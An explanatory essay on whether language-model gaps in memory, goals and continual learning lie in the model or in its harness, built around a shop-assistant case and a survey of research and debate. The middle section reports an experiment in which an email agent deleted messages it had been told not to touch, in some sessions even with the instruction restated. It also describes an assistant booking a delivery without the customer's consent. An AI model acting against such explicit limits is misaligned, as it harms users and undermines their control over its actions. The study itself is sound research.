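# Intelligence gaps and integration gaps in language models: memory, persistent goals and embodiment

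## What a language model does alone and what the system around it adds

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. On its own, it keeps nothing from one use to the next, has no aim beyond what its input supplies, and has no body. Yet products built on these models carry on conversations for weeks and work through programming tasks that take hours. Much of the difference comes from ordinary software around the model. Some people think this software makes up for abilities that the model lacks and that only a new kind of model will supply. Others think the model already has these abilities and the software lets it use them.

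To follow the dispute, one has to distinguish three things. The *model* is the trained network alone. The *harness* (also "scaffold" or "wrapper") is the software that runs the model, gives it tools and controls what text goes into it. The *system* is the model and harness together, with their stored data and tools.

Suppose a shop puts an assistant built on a language model in charge of complaints. On a Monday, a customer writes that her new washing machine arrived with a cracked drum. She wants a replacement, not a refund, and asks that nobody book a delivery until she has confirmed the date. The case takes three weeks to settle.

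### One call

The customer's message enters the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The new text is the reply, and producing it does not change the weights.

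The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model's whole operation as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a. The function keeps nothing from one call to the next. If a customer messages a shop on Monday and writes "Any news?" on Tuesday, and the shop's software passes on only those two words, Monday's message plays no part in Tuesday's computation. It would therefore be misleading to say that the model has a bad memory.

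### The parts of a harness

The simplest way to make up for a model's lack of memory between requests is to save the transcript and send it again. When a user returns on Tuesday to a conversation begun on Monday, the software sends Monday's message, Monday's reply and the new question as one prompt. Programmers do this themselves when they use the AI company Anthropic's interface to its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, that interface is stateless by default, and the caller sends the full history with every request. The same guide mentions that programmers can write the earlier replies themselves. The model has no record of its own to check a transcript against, so an invented transcript works as well as a real one.

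Companies will also store the transcript on their own servers. Anthropic's trial version expires five minutes after the last request, too soon for a three-week case. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default and offers conversation records without that limit. This storage is part of the service, not the model. OpenAI still bills all the earlier input tokens in a chain for each new response.

The transcript lets the assistant hold a conversation, but it needs tools and a loop to find out whether the shop has another machine. *From Prompt to Harness* (2026) describes one such loop. The harness first assembles a prompt from the new input, any history or memory it selects, and descriptions of the available tools. The model's output may then contain a tool call, such as a stock query for the customer's machine. The harness checks the call before running it. If the call is valid, the harness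 runs it and adds the result to the next prompt, labelled with the call it answers. If the call is invalid, the harness adds a rejection notice instead. In either case, it then calls the model again. The cycle stops when an output contains no tool calls or the harness reaches a set limit, and the harness saves a record. With this loop, the assistant can look up the order on Monday morning, find the warehouse empty and order a machine from the supplier. Even crude loops gave systems new abilities. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) cites Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two 2023 projects that sustained behaviour no single prompt could by wrapping a model in a loop with a task queue, stored memory and web access.

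Many models now produce private reasoning before the visible reply. Suppose that Monday's reasoning compares two sets of photographs and concludes that the courier cracked the drum, but the reply says only that a replacement is on order. An ordinary transcript would include only the reply, so the conclusion would be lost. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* shows a conversation in which reasoning tokens are discarded after each step, and urges programmers to pass the reasoning back when the model is using tools. Anthropic's interface once removed earlier reasoning automatically, as *Understanding the context window* described in 2025. On Anthropic's newer models, the reasoning stays available if the caller returns it unaltered, but *Preserved thinking* warns that some models cannot use another model's reasoning and will reply without it. Such settings can change test scores greatly, as OpenAI's *How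 enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports.

By the second week the case has grown to dozens of emails, stock queries and courier forms, and it reaches the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens in one request, counting input, working and output. Dropping the oldest messages would remove the complaint itself. The usual alternative is *compaction*, in which the harness replaces the history with a summary, usually written by a model, once the history reaches a set fraction of the limit. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives a second reason to do this, which is that response quality falls as a conversation grows. Compaction loses detail, however. In the design that *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes, summaries keep what people decided and what failed, but leave out the steps that led there. The shop can't always check what a summary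 kept, because some compacted records, such as those OpenAI returns, are encrypted and not meant for people to read.

Notes and retrieval recover some of the lost detail. The model can use a tool to write notes to a file, such as "customer wants a replacement, confirm date first", and the harness can load that file at the start of every later session. The harness can also archive everything and search it. *LANTERN* (2026) stores each exchange in a database outside the model, with a summary of at most 1,200 characters, without a model call. After a compaction, it searches the archive in four ways, merges the results and puts up to 6,000 characters of them back into the prompt. In the third week, the assistant can then quote what the customer said on the first Monday, if the search finds it.

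So far, a call starts only when somebody writes in. The supplier promised the machine for the twelfth day, but if no message arrives that day, no call takes place and the system does not detect that the date has passed. A *scheduler* is a timer or trigger that starts a call without the customer. The call can pick up the earlier work from a stored log. In the system that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, a complete record of events sits outside both the harness and the context window, and a fresh harness can read it and resume from the last event. Anthropic built this so that work would survive a crash, but a timer could also start a harness that resumes from the log. The assistant can then follow up with the supplier without a message from the customer. Its three-week pursuit of the replacement consists of a few dozen short calls, and the harness supplies the aim from a file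 at each one.

### Where memory can live

All of this leaves three places for anything that lasts longer than a moment.

| Place | What it holds in the washing-machine case | What changes it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | General knowledge: how drums crack, how to write a civil letter | Training | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
| Context window | The prompt of the current call and the text produced so far | The harness, which assembles it for each call | One call |
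| External store | Transcript, case notes, event log | The harness, or the model through a tool | Until someone deletes it |

Weights are a poor place to store the customer's wishes. Zhou and colleagues note that updating even one fact there means retraining or a delicate edit that may disturb other abilities, and that one set of weights has to serve millions of users. Methods for changing weights after deployment exist, but the shop's assistant uses none. An external store has room for the state of this case, how earlier cases with the same courier went, the shop's rules on refunds, and this customer's preferences. But this stored information affects a reply only if the harness loads it into the context window.

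### Intelligence gaps and integration gaps

Without a harness, the assistant fails on the second day. A failure is an *integration gap* if it goes away when someone gives the same model the missing part. It is an *intelligence gap* if it remains even when the system supplies everything the task needs, so that only a different model would remove it. The "Any news?" failure is an integration gap, because giving the model a transcript fixes it.

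"Intelligence gap" and "integration gap" are not established terms. People have much the same dispute using the terms "scaffolding" (what the surrounding software contributes), "elicitation" (how much of a model's ability a given set-up brings out) and "unhobbling" (removing handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it has). Others do not make this distinction. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) list weak persistent memory and poorly maintained goals among "cognitive capability gaps". They consider the model's reliance on largely external memory a remaining shortcoming, whereas an engineer at the shop would call that same memory the solution.

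The definitions are vague about what counts as a "part". Van Duijn and colleagues collect experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which a model wrote a correct algorithm for a problem but made errors when it had to carry out the algorithm itself. The errors stop when an ordinary interpreter runs the program. Taken literally, the definition makes this an integration gap, even though the interpreter performs the step at which the model failed. By the same logic, one could add a human expert to the harness, and no gap would ever count as an intelligence gap. It seems better to count something as a part only if it supplies information, storage or a means of acting, and as a substitute if it takes over the reasoning in question. This distinction is not sharp, and people will draw it differently.

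An integration gap can still be partly due to a weakness in the model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as its context window filled, and its engineers fixed this by having the harness start with a fresh context. When they next tried Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the fix was no longer needed. The failure was an integration gap by the definition above, because changing the harness fixed it, but switching to a better model also removed it.

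### A missing part and a badly used one

In the third week, the assistant books a delivery for Thursday, though the customer hasn't confirmed. The user can't tell why. Her condition may no longer have been in the prompt when the model made the booking, or it may have been there and the model booked anyway.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to separating the model's contribution from that of the system around it. They had an agent built on the model gpt-oss-120b review an email inbox and suggest deletions, but told it not to act until instructed. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary. A scripted message then prompted the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30.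 The summary kept the instruction not to act in 25 sessions, and the agent violated it in 2 of them. In the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 28.

When the researchers reran the sessions from the same summaries and mailbox, with the instruction restated in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100. The earlier failures look like the result of a missing part, but the cause of these 13 is harder to identify. The agent broke an instruction that was in its prompt, which suggests a fault in the model. But in the session the paper illustrates, the summary had also changed the job to deleting promotional and spam emails, so the agent may have had a misleading brief alongside a correct instruction. The lack of deletions before compaction is not a perfect control either, because the message urging the agent to continue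 came only afterwards.

Across a wider set of tests, the summaries kept an average of 17% of such conditions. When Wang and colleagues added a separate component to extract the conditions and append them to the summary, more than 90% survived, with no change to the model or to the program that wrote the summaries. A change to the surrounding system therefore prevented most of the loss, even though a model had written many of the faulty summaries.

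A failed search causes the same confusion, because a system that fails to retrieve the right record behaves as though it had never remembered it, as Zhou and colleagues observe. The shop's engineers therefore have to check the prompt of the call that booked the delivery rather than the database, which may hold the customer's condition even if the model never received it. If the condition is missing from the prompt, they should add it and run the call again. If it is there, they still cannot conclude that they need a better model, since models use material in the middle of a long prompt less reliably than material at either end. Moving the condition to the end of the prompt, which is a change to the harness, may be enough to fix the error.

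## The view that the gaps lie in the surrounding system

The shop's engineers could keep finding out after each failure what the prompt lacked and changing the harness to supply it. Some people expect such repairs to solve nearly all of the problem. They think that current language models, or ordinary successors to them, are intelligent enough to look after a case for three weeks or to get better at a job. On this view, the models lack information, storage and something to start them at the right moment. If so, better harnesses should close the gaps without a new kind of model.

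### Intelligence without goals of its own

The boldest claim that models are already intelligent enough comes from Chen, Belkin and colleagues in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 essay in *Nature*. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. This requires strong performance in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, but not perfection, mastery of every field or a mind built like a human one. As Erika Johnson of the University of California explains, they sort the evidence into tiers. The first is adequate conversation, and the second includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving. They judged that leading models had reached both. The third tier is revolutionary discoveries, which few humans make either.

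Chen and colleagues do not include independent goals on the list. They grant that models do not form such goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user triggers a task, but they argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy". A reader quotes the passage at length in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They set aside the lack of a body in much the same way.

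One can extend the argument to memory. In the same discussion, David Duffy likens language models to people with various neurological deficits, including Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder in which patients cannot recall earlier conversations. Duffy doesn't think such a deficit deprives anyone of general intelligence. If that is right, the assistant that cannot answer "Any news?" may be generally intelligent despite its poor memory.

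If intelligence is defined to exclude autonomy, a lack of goals cannot be an intelligence gap, but this follows from the choice of definition and leaves open whether a harness can supply the goals. Will Conner, also writing at Daily Nous, proposes instead that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to novel situations and pursue them adaptively. He complains that the Oracle passage contains almost no argument against this definition. Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, and then call it bias when critics ask for a human ability such as motor control. Story's point also applies to memory, since getting to know a customer over three weeks looks like a cognitive task that humans do.

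A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, gives a fuller argument for counting goals as part of intelligence. The commenter argues that general intelligence means competence in open-ended situations, where nobody has specified the task. A system that cannot work out what is worth doing can therefore only supply possible responses, and the intelligence belongs to whoever chooses among them. Another commenter replies that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals and return to them after a dead end. On this account, models' lack of their own goals is "probably more like a product choice", because companies want predictable models, and researchers have built experimental agents that do develop their own goals. Setting subgoals shows that models can organise work under an aim that somebody has given them, but it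 is poor evidence about whether they could choose the aim well.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reject the definition on historical grounds. They prefer an older standard, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter formalised in 2007: an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. They argue that models fall short of it because they "lack persistent goals" and depend on people to formulate tasks, evaluate the results and correct mistakes. On goals, a defender of harnesses can reply that the shop's assistant pursues a replacement for three weeks because a file supplies the aim at every call. The dependence on people is harder to answer. A person who sets the task and catches the errors is doing part of the reasoning, and so is substituting for the model's intelligence rather than supplying a missing part of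 the system. But this dependence could shrink as ordinary models improve, so it does not show that a new kind of model is necessary.

Other critics object to inferring intelligence from behaviour. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues at Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could produce the right typed answer to everything, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the known mechanism of a language model, statistical optimisation of token prediction, already explains its behaviour, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. Maudlin's table shows that good output cannot be the definition of intelligence, but not that models resemble the table. Vannacci's argument seems weaker, because knowing how developers train a model is very different from knowing how it solves a problem. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, told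 Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged. Both objections would apply just as well to a model that stored every memory in its weights, so neither helps to locate the gaps.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, criticizes the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is a mix of different abilities. This view is useful here because it lets one ask whether a harness makes up for a missing memory without first deciding whether the model counts as intelligent.

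### Changing the task

Zhou and colleagues give an engineer's version of this view in their review, which is built on an idea they call externalization. Developers move a burden out of the model and into some lasting structure, leaving the model a task it can do more reliably. The idea draws on the psychologist Donald Norman, who observed that a shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easy one of recognising the items on the page, without enlarging anyone's memory.

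In their account, developers have moved outward from the model, first trying to improve the weights, then the prompt, and now increasingly the harness. They also match three recurring weaknesses of a bare model to structures that help with them. Stored memory helps with continuity. Written procedures, which they call skills, help with the model's tendency to work out a long routine afresh each time, with varying results. Fixed message formats, or protocols, help make its dealings with tools and other programs less brittle. The shop's assistant might therefore get a case file, a standard procedure for claims against couriers and an order form that rejects entries without a date, without any change to the model.

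According to Zhou and colleagues, many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changes like these. They support this claim mainly by citing other surveys and frameworks, and it would be hard to quantify. They also keep the model as the core reasoning engine. Recognition is easier than recall, but the model still has to do the recognising. If it reads the customer's condition and books the delivery anyway, it has failed at the easier task.

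### Notes in place of learning

Improvement over time is a harder case for this view than memory for facts. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that models cannot get better at a job the way a human employee does, and that this would hold them back for years. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in the newsletter Interconnects that Patel was asking for the wrong thing, because AI developers need not reproduce the way people learn, just as aircraft designers did not need to build a better bird. Lambert expects that systems built on language models will learn continually, though not like humans, and calls this "a systems problem rather than a learning problem".

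Lambert thinks the problem is that people don't give models enough context. A human assistant who edits for Patel learns from months of conversations, drafts and reactions, while a model gets only a prompt. Hardly anyone has put all the relevant context of their job into a form a model can read. Lambert's own archive of posts came to perhaps 500,000 tokens by a model's estimate, which would fit in the context windows of some models in 2025, but Lambert had never tried giving it to one. Given the whole archive, with each post tagged by topic and performance, a model could probably make useful suggestions for the next post. Lambert expected better management of such material in 2026, and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027.

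Lambert admits to not having tried it, which matters because the argument depends on what models would do with context they have not yet had. Lambert also limits the claim, saying that harder work, such as new biological research, needs agentic behaviour that models must learn from scratch in training, and that this kind of continual learning may not lead to what AI leaders call superintelligence.

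The forum essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* explains how such a system might work. In its proposal, the weights stay fixed after deployment because a day's work yields very little training data, and training on it tends to cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning destroys old abilities. Instead, the model keeps notes, much as the shop's assistant does. After each task it writes a few short notes to be included in every future call, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German", and longer documentation to look up when needed.

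How long could this go on before the notes filled the context window? The essay works through an example with invented numbers. Suppose the window holds 1,000,000 tokens and a task needs 500,000 of them, which leaves 500,000 for notes. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the space lasts

500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

The author supposes that by then the developer will have released a better model, which inherits the notes, compresses them and perhaps has a larger context window. With a tenth as many new notes a day, the space would last more than a year.

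The author says that all this works only moderately well so far, because good notes are hard to write. The model has to work out which parts of what it knows came from the current job and which any fresh copy would already have, and then predict how a fresh copy will react to the note. Reading notes well is also difficult. In the author's experience, the model Kimi K2.5 brings an irrelevant note about apples into its answers, while Claude ignores it.

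The essay proposes training this ability directly. After a task, the model would write notes, and fresh copies of the model would attempt further tasks with those notes. Most of these tasks would resemble the first, but about a tenth would be quite different, to teach the model when to disregard a note. The reward would combine the scores on all the tasks and subtract a little for length. The author had not tested the scheme.

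This remedy changes the weights. If Kimi and Claude receive the same note and only Kimi misuses it, part of the fault lies in Kimi, and more storage won't fix it. This leaves a more modest but still substantial claim, that developers can close the gap by training familiar kinds of model to use their notes, without a method for changing weights while the model is in use.

A comment below the essay reports a case where the harness alone had a larger effect. In a design called a recursive language model, the harness keeps a long text as a variable in a program, and the model writes code to search the text or to call itself on pieces of it. Results on long texts improved greatly without special training, even when the texts would have fit in the context window. With GPT-5, the typical cost hardly changed, but the runs took several times longer.

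*Prosaic Continual Learning* concedes that, under its scheme, notes can give a model information but only the next model will be more intelligent. It does not treat this as a problem, since adults keep acquiring knowledge and skill without getting better at abstract reasoning. But people also acquire skills they cannot put into words, and written notes seem a poor substitute for that kind of learning.

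### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a reason in 1998 to accept files as a real form of memory. Their *parity principle* holds that if something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside, then it is part of the thinking. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) retells their best-known example, in which Otto and Inga are on their way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers what she needs to know, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he always carries. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his memory.

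For the shop's assistant, the principle implies that case notes in a file can be as much a part of the system's memory as anything in the weights. *The Library Theorem* (2026) takes this view and treats a model with an indexed file system as a different cognitive system, rather than the same model with a tool.

Clark and Chalmers set conditions for a notebook to count, though. According to *Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026), the notebook must be a constant in Otto's life, its contents must be easily available, and Otto must trust them automatically. Clark and Chalmers also suggested, more tentatively, that Otto should have consciously endorsed the contents in the past.

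A note file does well on constancy if the harness loads it into every call. An archive that the model must decide to search does worse, because the model may not search it, whereas Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook. Khan and Lipizzi tested this with agents that planned a trip over six turns, with a context window too small to hold the whole conversation. Agents on four GPT-5-class models recalled none of five facts at the end without a store, and between 3.6 and 4.8 on average with one. The agents wrote as many as 17 items to the store during a run but read from it exactly once, and that search returned at most eight items. Every missing fact was in the store. When the researchers added code that stopped the agents from saving duplicates, which had crowded out other facts, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0.

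This is a very clear integration gap, since the models stayed the same while recall went from nothing to almost everything. However, the test covered only five facts about a trip, far less than an agent would need to remember from three weeks of work. A simpler method also did slightly better. Agents that were told to restate the facts in every reply recalled all five. The store's advantage was that it became cheaper as the conversation grew.

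How easily an agent can use a memory store depends partly on speed. Khan and Lipizzi measured access times of about 100 microseconds for a store inside the agent's own process and about 110 milliseconds for one across a network, compared with roughly a second for one step of model reasoning. They then had a model check a store before each of twelve actions, to avoid repeating itself, and allowed a fixed time for these checks. The model repeated no actions with the fast store and an average of 7.2 with the slow one. The time allowed was too short for even one look-up in the slow store, so the experiment shows what happens when a model can't consult its memory. The slow store would have worked with a longer allowance, and most office tasks could accommodate a delay of a tenth of a second.

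Trust is the most awkward condition. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that Otto does not check his notebook for errors, whereas people ought to check what a language model tells them, so a model that somebody uses well fails the condition. A model that reads its own notes may trust them too little or too much. *The Library Theorem* warns that a model which "already knows" the answer may ignore the store, and then the store is no longer part of its thinking. Kimi trusts the apple note too much, and any model may do the same when a bad summary has changed the job. The shop needs a system that relies on its notes when they are accurate and relevant. Automatic trust is a poor standard for this, and the model itself has to judge when to rely on a note.

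Even a note file that met every condition would not settle the philosophical question of whether the file is part of a mind. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected in 2001 that a tight connection to a mind does not make something part of that mind, and Khan and Lipizzi accept that no measurement of speed or reliability can answer this objection. Zhou and colleagues use the idea of the extended mind without its stronger claims about what a mind is. The engineering view does not need those claims, because the customer gets her washing machine whether or not the file is part of a mind. It may not need strict parity between tool and brain either. *Hallucinating with AI* explains that later writers in the same tradition think a tool, more like Lambert's aeroplane than Otto's notebook, can extend thinking by complementing the brain instead of matching it.

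### What people at the laboratories expect

*Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, collects several optimistic statements about continual learning from people who build the models. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the company had some evidence that continual learning would be easier than it looks. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Anthropic sells these systems, and neither statement, as quoted, includes the evidence.

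Others with comparable experience disagreed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel later in 2025. Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, expected a major change to the algorithms, perhaps three to five big papers away. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a human-level learner would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving and absorb the result without losing old memories, which nobody had yet demonstrated.

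The optimists' forecasts also support the harness view less than they seem to. *Prosaic Continual Learning* credits Amodei with discussing the use of context in place of weight changes, but Douglas's prediction, as Transformer reports it, does not depend on any particular method. It would come true even if a laboratory solved continual learning with a new architecture that updated its own weights while working, in which case the people who expected better harnesses to be enough would have been wrong.

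## The view that the gaps lie in the model

Suppose the shop's case files are complete and the harness loads the relevant parts at every call. After a year, the assistant might still handle a complaint no better than it did in its first week, whereas a person in the same job would have learned which couriers dispute every claim and which customers prefer a phone call. People who locate the gaps in the model expect this difference to last. Their view implies that some failures will persist with any harness and that only a different model will remove them.

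### No marks for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to measure how much ability an AI is missing. It defines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The list of abilities is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests. There are ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score, and physical skills are deliberately left out. An AI must score 100% to qualify as an AGI.

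| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

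In August 2026 the paper's project page still listed only these two older models, so the table gives little information about current ones. The totals also depend on the equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as one reasonable choice among many. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

To test memory storage, an examiner tells the system something, gives it 48 hours or a week of other experience, and then asks about it in a new session. Four of the ten points are for linking unrelated things, such as a face and a name. Three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and past events, and three are for exact recall. In one item, the system reads a 3,000-word story and later answers questions about the plot. In another, the user asks the system to use the Oxford comma, and a week later the examiner checks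 whether it does so without a reminder.

The new session ensures that the answer comes from long-term storage rather than the context window. The examiner must also switch off external tools, such as internet search. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test each underlying ability, and they worry that a system can reach the right answer by using a strength to cover for a weakness. They call these workarounds "capability contortions". One is to feed everything into a long context window, which uses working memory in place of long-term storage. They say this is inefficient, takes a lot of computation, and breaks down on tasks that build up days or weeks of context. Another is to search a database and add the results to the prompt. They think this hides both the model's unreliable access to what it learned in training and its lack of memory of its own experience.

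Under these rules, the result for a model with fixed weights is predictable without running the test. As with "Any news?", nothing from the first session enters the later prompt, so the model can only guess.

Critics of the definition object that switching off the tools therefore guarantees the score of zero. They also think the ban is selective. GPT-5 took the test in a mode that lets it write out its reasoning before some answers, which uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in reasoning, but it lost no marks for this. One could reply that written reasoning comes from the model, while a database is external. This rule is workable, but it defines a contortion by where the help comes from, and so assumes that memory has to be inside the model.

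To find out where a gap lies, it seems better to compare a person who has paper with a model that has its files, since that is how both of them would work. Banning notes affects the two differently. An adult who takes these tests without a notebook can still name a stranger's hobby two days later, because the brain stores new memories. A model with fixed weights has nowhere to store them without its files. If a note file is like a notebook, it is fair to take it away. If it is more like the part of the brain that forms memories, taking it away is closer to surgery, and anyone who accepts Clark and Chalmers's parity principle will probably see it this way.

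On that comparison, much of the zero score looks like an integration gap, because a file can easily hold a phone number, a limerick or a preference about commas. The claim about weeks of accumulated context is harder to dismiss, because it could be true even of a system with excellent files. But it conflicts with the calculation in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, in which the notes fit for 50 days.

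Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module that would continually adjust the model's weights to take in its experiences. Their example is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train without altering the original ones. Transformer compares the missing component to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that lets people store new experiences without overwriting old ones. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes current systems as having two enormous memories, the trained weights and the context window, with no pathway between them. An adapter changes the numbers that turn a prompt into an answer, so it produces a different model, even though an engineer could fairly call it an add-on. A failure that only an adapter could remove would therefore be an intelligence gap.

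### Notes for the next student

Patel argues for the same conclusion from experience of trying to use the models at work. In an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (June 2025), Patel described spending more than a hundred hours on tools for preparing episodes. The jobs were short, text-only tasks such as tidying a transcript or choosing clips to post. Patel rated the models 5 out of 10 and found no good way to make them improve. The human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. Patel concluded that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice, and less because of raw intelligence.

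Patel argues that a better prompt can't do the same, and compares prompting to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student makes one attempt, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has also never played. However good the instructions become, no student will play well on the first try. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* repeated the argument in August 2026, but with the students writing the notes, as a model does when it leaves files for its next session. It argued that even an endless line of students would fail, because at some point the experience has to get into a brain.

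The saxophone example favours Patel's side, because much of what a saxophonist learns concerns breath and fingers and is hard to put into words, while more of office work can be written down. Patel allows for this by saying that summaries will be brittle outside software engineering, which deals mostly with text. Even in software engineering, the coding tool Claude Code would often undo a hard-won improvement after compaction, because the summary had left out the reason for it. But a fuller summary might have prevented that, so it is poor evidence for a gap in the model.

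Patel's experience of writing essays with a model also suggests a simpler fix. The model's first few paragraphs were bad, but after Patel rewrote one and told the model that its version was poor, it began to make good suggestions for the next. It had picked up a style from an example with its weights unchanged, and it lost the style when the session ended. Saving the rewritten paragraphs themselves, rather than a summary of them, and loading them next time might well be enough to keep the style. This is in the spirit of Lambert's reply in Interconnects that models lack context. It is less clear that this would be enough for everything an editor learns in six months, because the editor never writes much of it down and may not be able to.

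Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply below the essay, disputes a different step. Patel had dismissed reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely, because someone would have to build a practice environment for each part of an editor's job. Greenblatt's best guess is that people learn at work in much the same way, with their brains updating when they notice that something went well or badly. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt regards these as differences of degree, and both are shrinking. Ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably work for Patel's podcast tasks, though no company offers this as an easy feature. Greenblatt also thinks that models fail at most useful tasks for other reasons, such as confusion.

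If Greenblatt is right, Patel has found a gap in the model but overestimated how hard it is to close. The weights do have to change, but developers may already know how to change them.

### Skills trained in one at a time

Patel later looked for evidence in AI companies' spending. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of firms building practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they may use. If models will soon teach themselves on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close. Patel thinks the spending shows that the companies don't expect models to teach themselves soon.

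Spending is weak evidence for that, since a company that expected self-taught models in three years would still want to sell one that can use Excel today. Patel's laboratory example is stronger. A biologist who expected slow progress described having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that you could easily train a model for it. Patel accepts that this is possible, but says it would not be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task. Jobs consist of hundreds of such tasks, which differ between workplaces and from day to day, and a human worker learns them from a few words of explanation.

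One answer is that teaching a skill once, in training, is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel agrees for browsers and other common tools, but not for skills that only one company needs. A June 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website presents the optimists' more ambitious answer. They can grant that models learn from data about a million times less efficiently than people do and still consider training worthwhile, because a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. They expect that enough training will produce general problem-solving skills, including the ability to work on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Models with those skills would not need a separate pipeline for macrophages.

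The evidence for such general skill was mixed. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that models have improved mainly because developers added more and better data, and that it is unclear whether they have become much more efficient at learning from it. Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this fundamental. Both points concern learning during training. A model that learned slowly in training could still learn quickly from its context window, which is the ability the assistant would need to adapt to the shop.

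Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed give a reason why training in advance may never be enough. They founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Their "big world hypothesis", described in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. This seems right for the shop, whose couriers change their rules without warning. But the assistant can record a new rule in a note, so although the hypothesis supports constant updating, it doesn't show that the updates have to go into the weights.

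Patel has since revised the forecast much more than the diagnosis. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December Patel still thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, and found it very implausible that automated researchers could invent it while lacking learning abilities that children have. By November 2026 Patel had accepted the idea of automated research. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most and the best experts in every field by 2030. This forecast rests largely on mathematics, where AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks that AI research, like mathematics, offers many results that are easy to check.

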